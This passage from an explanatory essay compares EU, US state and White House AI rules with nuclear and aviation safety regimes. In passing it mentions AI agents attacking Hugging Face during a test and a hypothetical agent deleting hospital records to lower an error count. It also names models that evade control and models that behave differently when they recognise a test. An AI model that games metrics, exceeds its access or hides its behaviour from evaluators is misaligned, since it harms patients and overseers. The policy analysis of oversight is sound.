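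The act's closest counterpart to Appendix B is Article 17, which requires a quality management system. Makers need written procedures for design control, testing, data management, correction and record-keeping, among other things, and must state which managers are responsible. But the article applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan, and not to general-purpose models as such. It may not cover a hospital agent that maintains patient records either.

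Makers of most high-risk systems may judge for themselves whether they comply. An independent body checks some systems, mainly those built into products that already need such a check under other EU laws. Operators also have duties, including following the maker's instructions and having competent people oversee the system. These rules have not taken effect yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems used in sensitive areas such as lending, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Companies had complained, fairly, that the technical standards were not ready, but the delay leaves people without these protections while the use of AI agents grows.

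The European Commission also withdrew a planned law on AI liability in 2025 and now relies mainly on rules that apply before harm occurs (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Micallef Grimaud adds that criminal law usually requires intent, which makes prosecution harder when an AI system causes the harm. Prosecutors can charge a spy who uses an AI agent to break into a network, but it is much less clear whom they could charge if an agent broke in on its own initiative.

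The revised Product Liability Directive, a separate law on defective products due to apply from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and the makers of AI systems as manufacturers. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone was careless (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). When judging whether a system was defective, a court may consider how it continues to learn after release. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer.

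According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), weak cybersecurity can count towards finding a product defective under the directive, and the maker is no less liable if a hacker exploited the flaw. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if a company refuses. This matters because a victim can rarely see an agent's logs.

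Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. If an agent deleted a hospital's records to lower an error count, the hospital could not recover its losses under the directive, but a patient injured because her doctors no longer had her records might be able to claim. Her case against the maker would be weaker if the agent had deleted the records because a technician entered the wrong address, since the agent would have done what it was told. It is also unclear whether a criminal's use of a model against somebody else makes the model defective.

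The new rules don't apply to products on the market before the deadline, and national laws may be late. By June 2026, only Hungary had adopted its law, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had still not published a draft, although its government expected to meet the deadline.

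### American states and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, these larger developers must, among other things, publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. Covering internal use is sensible because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not while serving a customer.

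The act defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that commits something like a crime without human oversight, or a model that evades control. The first is mainly a misuse risk, and the other two are mainly misalignment risks. New York's legislators could require preparation for both without deciding which is the greater danger.

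New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 in some cases. A new state office will supervise them, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review their safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company in the higher-revenue group, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may deter a developer more than the fine.

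California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 15 days to report incidents and protects employees who report dangers. That protection addresses a problem like the one that kept the Germanwings co-pilot silent, because people are more likely to report a danger if doing so doesn't end their career. Another Californian law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, but the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

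Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar to California's law but adds independent audits of whether developers comply, according to The Paypers. The value of these audits will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and who pays them, since an auditor who fears losing a client has a reason to be lenient.

At national level, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control:

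1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets faults fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This resembles the structure of Appendix B, with independent checks and a route to senior management. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single test method. A company could therefore choose a friendly auditor and an easy test and still keep its promise.

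| Rule | Who has the duty | Who checks from outside |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor quality rules (Appendix B) | Operator, including for contractors' work | NRC inspectors |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Maker | The Commission's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (delayed) | Mainly maker, partly operator | Independent body for some systems; authorities can investigate others |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Maker, importer or modifier | A court, after harm |
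| New York RAISE Act | Maker | State office, with a university centre |
| California SB 53 | Maker | State officials receive reports, but no audit |
| California AB 316 | Maker, modifier, operator or user | A court, after harm |
| Illinois SB 315 | Maker | Independent auditor |
| White House accord | Maker, by promise | Auditor, with no common standard |

Most of these rules fall on the maker, while nuclear law puts the main burden on the company that runs the plant. This difference makes sense because a power company can examine a valve it has bought, but a hospital that rents a model can't inspect its training or retrain it. But the hospital decides what the agent may delete, and outside the EU's delayed rules, none of the laws in the table requires it to take care before harm occurs. Other laws, such as those on medical privacy, may require this.

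### Where AI differs

Nuclear safeguards rely on the fact that nuclear material can't copy itself. Inspectors weigh and count it, and a shortage is a sign that some may have been taken. If a spy copies a model's weights, the original file is still there, so inspectors counting files would find nothing missing. Germs are a closer comparison because a thief can grow more from a trace. Governments could count the specialised chips needed to run large models, since chips can't copy themselves, but that wouldn't show which models were running on them.

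Copying also makes some kinds of safety work easier. A developer can run 3,000 copies of a model in simulations and repeat a failure as often as it likes, while an airline can't crash 3,000 planes to test a new door. But a fault in one copy is in all of them. Aviation has had this problem on a smaller scale. Regulators grounded the whole Boeing 737 MAX fleet in 2019 after two crashes. A developer could withdraw a faulty model from its own service in minutes, but not from people who had downloaded its weights.

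The NRC licenses the people who operate a reactor's controls, and the public has no access to those controls. But an AI agent may receive instructions from millions of customers and from any web page it reads. Rules that require good manufacturing can't deal with this alone, so high-risk uses also need something like an operator's licence. Programmes that give vetted users access to hacking tools are an early version, although companies run them and decide whom to admit.

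The most serious difference is that a reactor behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present, while an AI model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Appendix B requires companies to calibrate their instruments, on the assumption that the thing they measure doesn't react to being measured, which may not be true of such a model.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and reduce pollution until it was over. US regulators said in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers exposed the problem by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them in ordinary traffic, and the EU later made road tests compulsory. This supports monitoring AI systems in real use as well as in a laboratory. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the deception into software that investigators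 could read, whereas an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to.

The Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately crashed his plane in 2015 is in some ways a better comparison for AI than a reactor. He passed his examinations, knew what the examiners were looking for and waited until nobody could stop him. On the flight to Barcelona earlier that morning, he had set the target altitude to 100 feet several times while alone in the cockpit, apparently as a rehearsal. The flight recorder stored these settings, but investigators found them only after the crash. An AI developer can read an agent's actions as they happen and pause the agent within minutes, which no airline could do with a pilot in 2015.

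That advantage helps the public only if someone other than the developer can confirm that the monitoring works. The EU's AI Office can request access to a model, and Illinois will require audits, but none of these laws stations inspectors inside an AI company as the NRC does at a reactor. The closest arrangement so far is a team of six from Apollo Research at OpenAI, under a four-month agreement.
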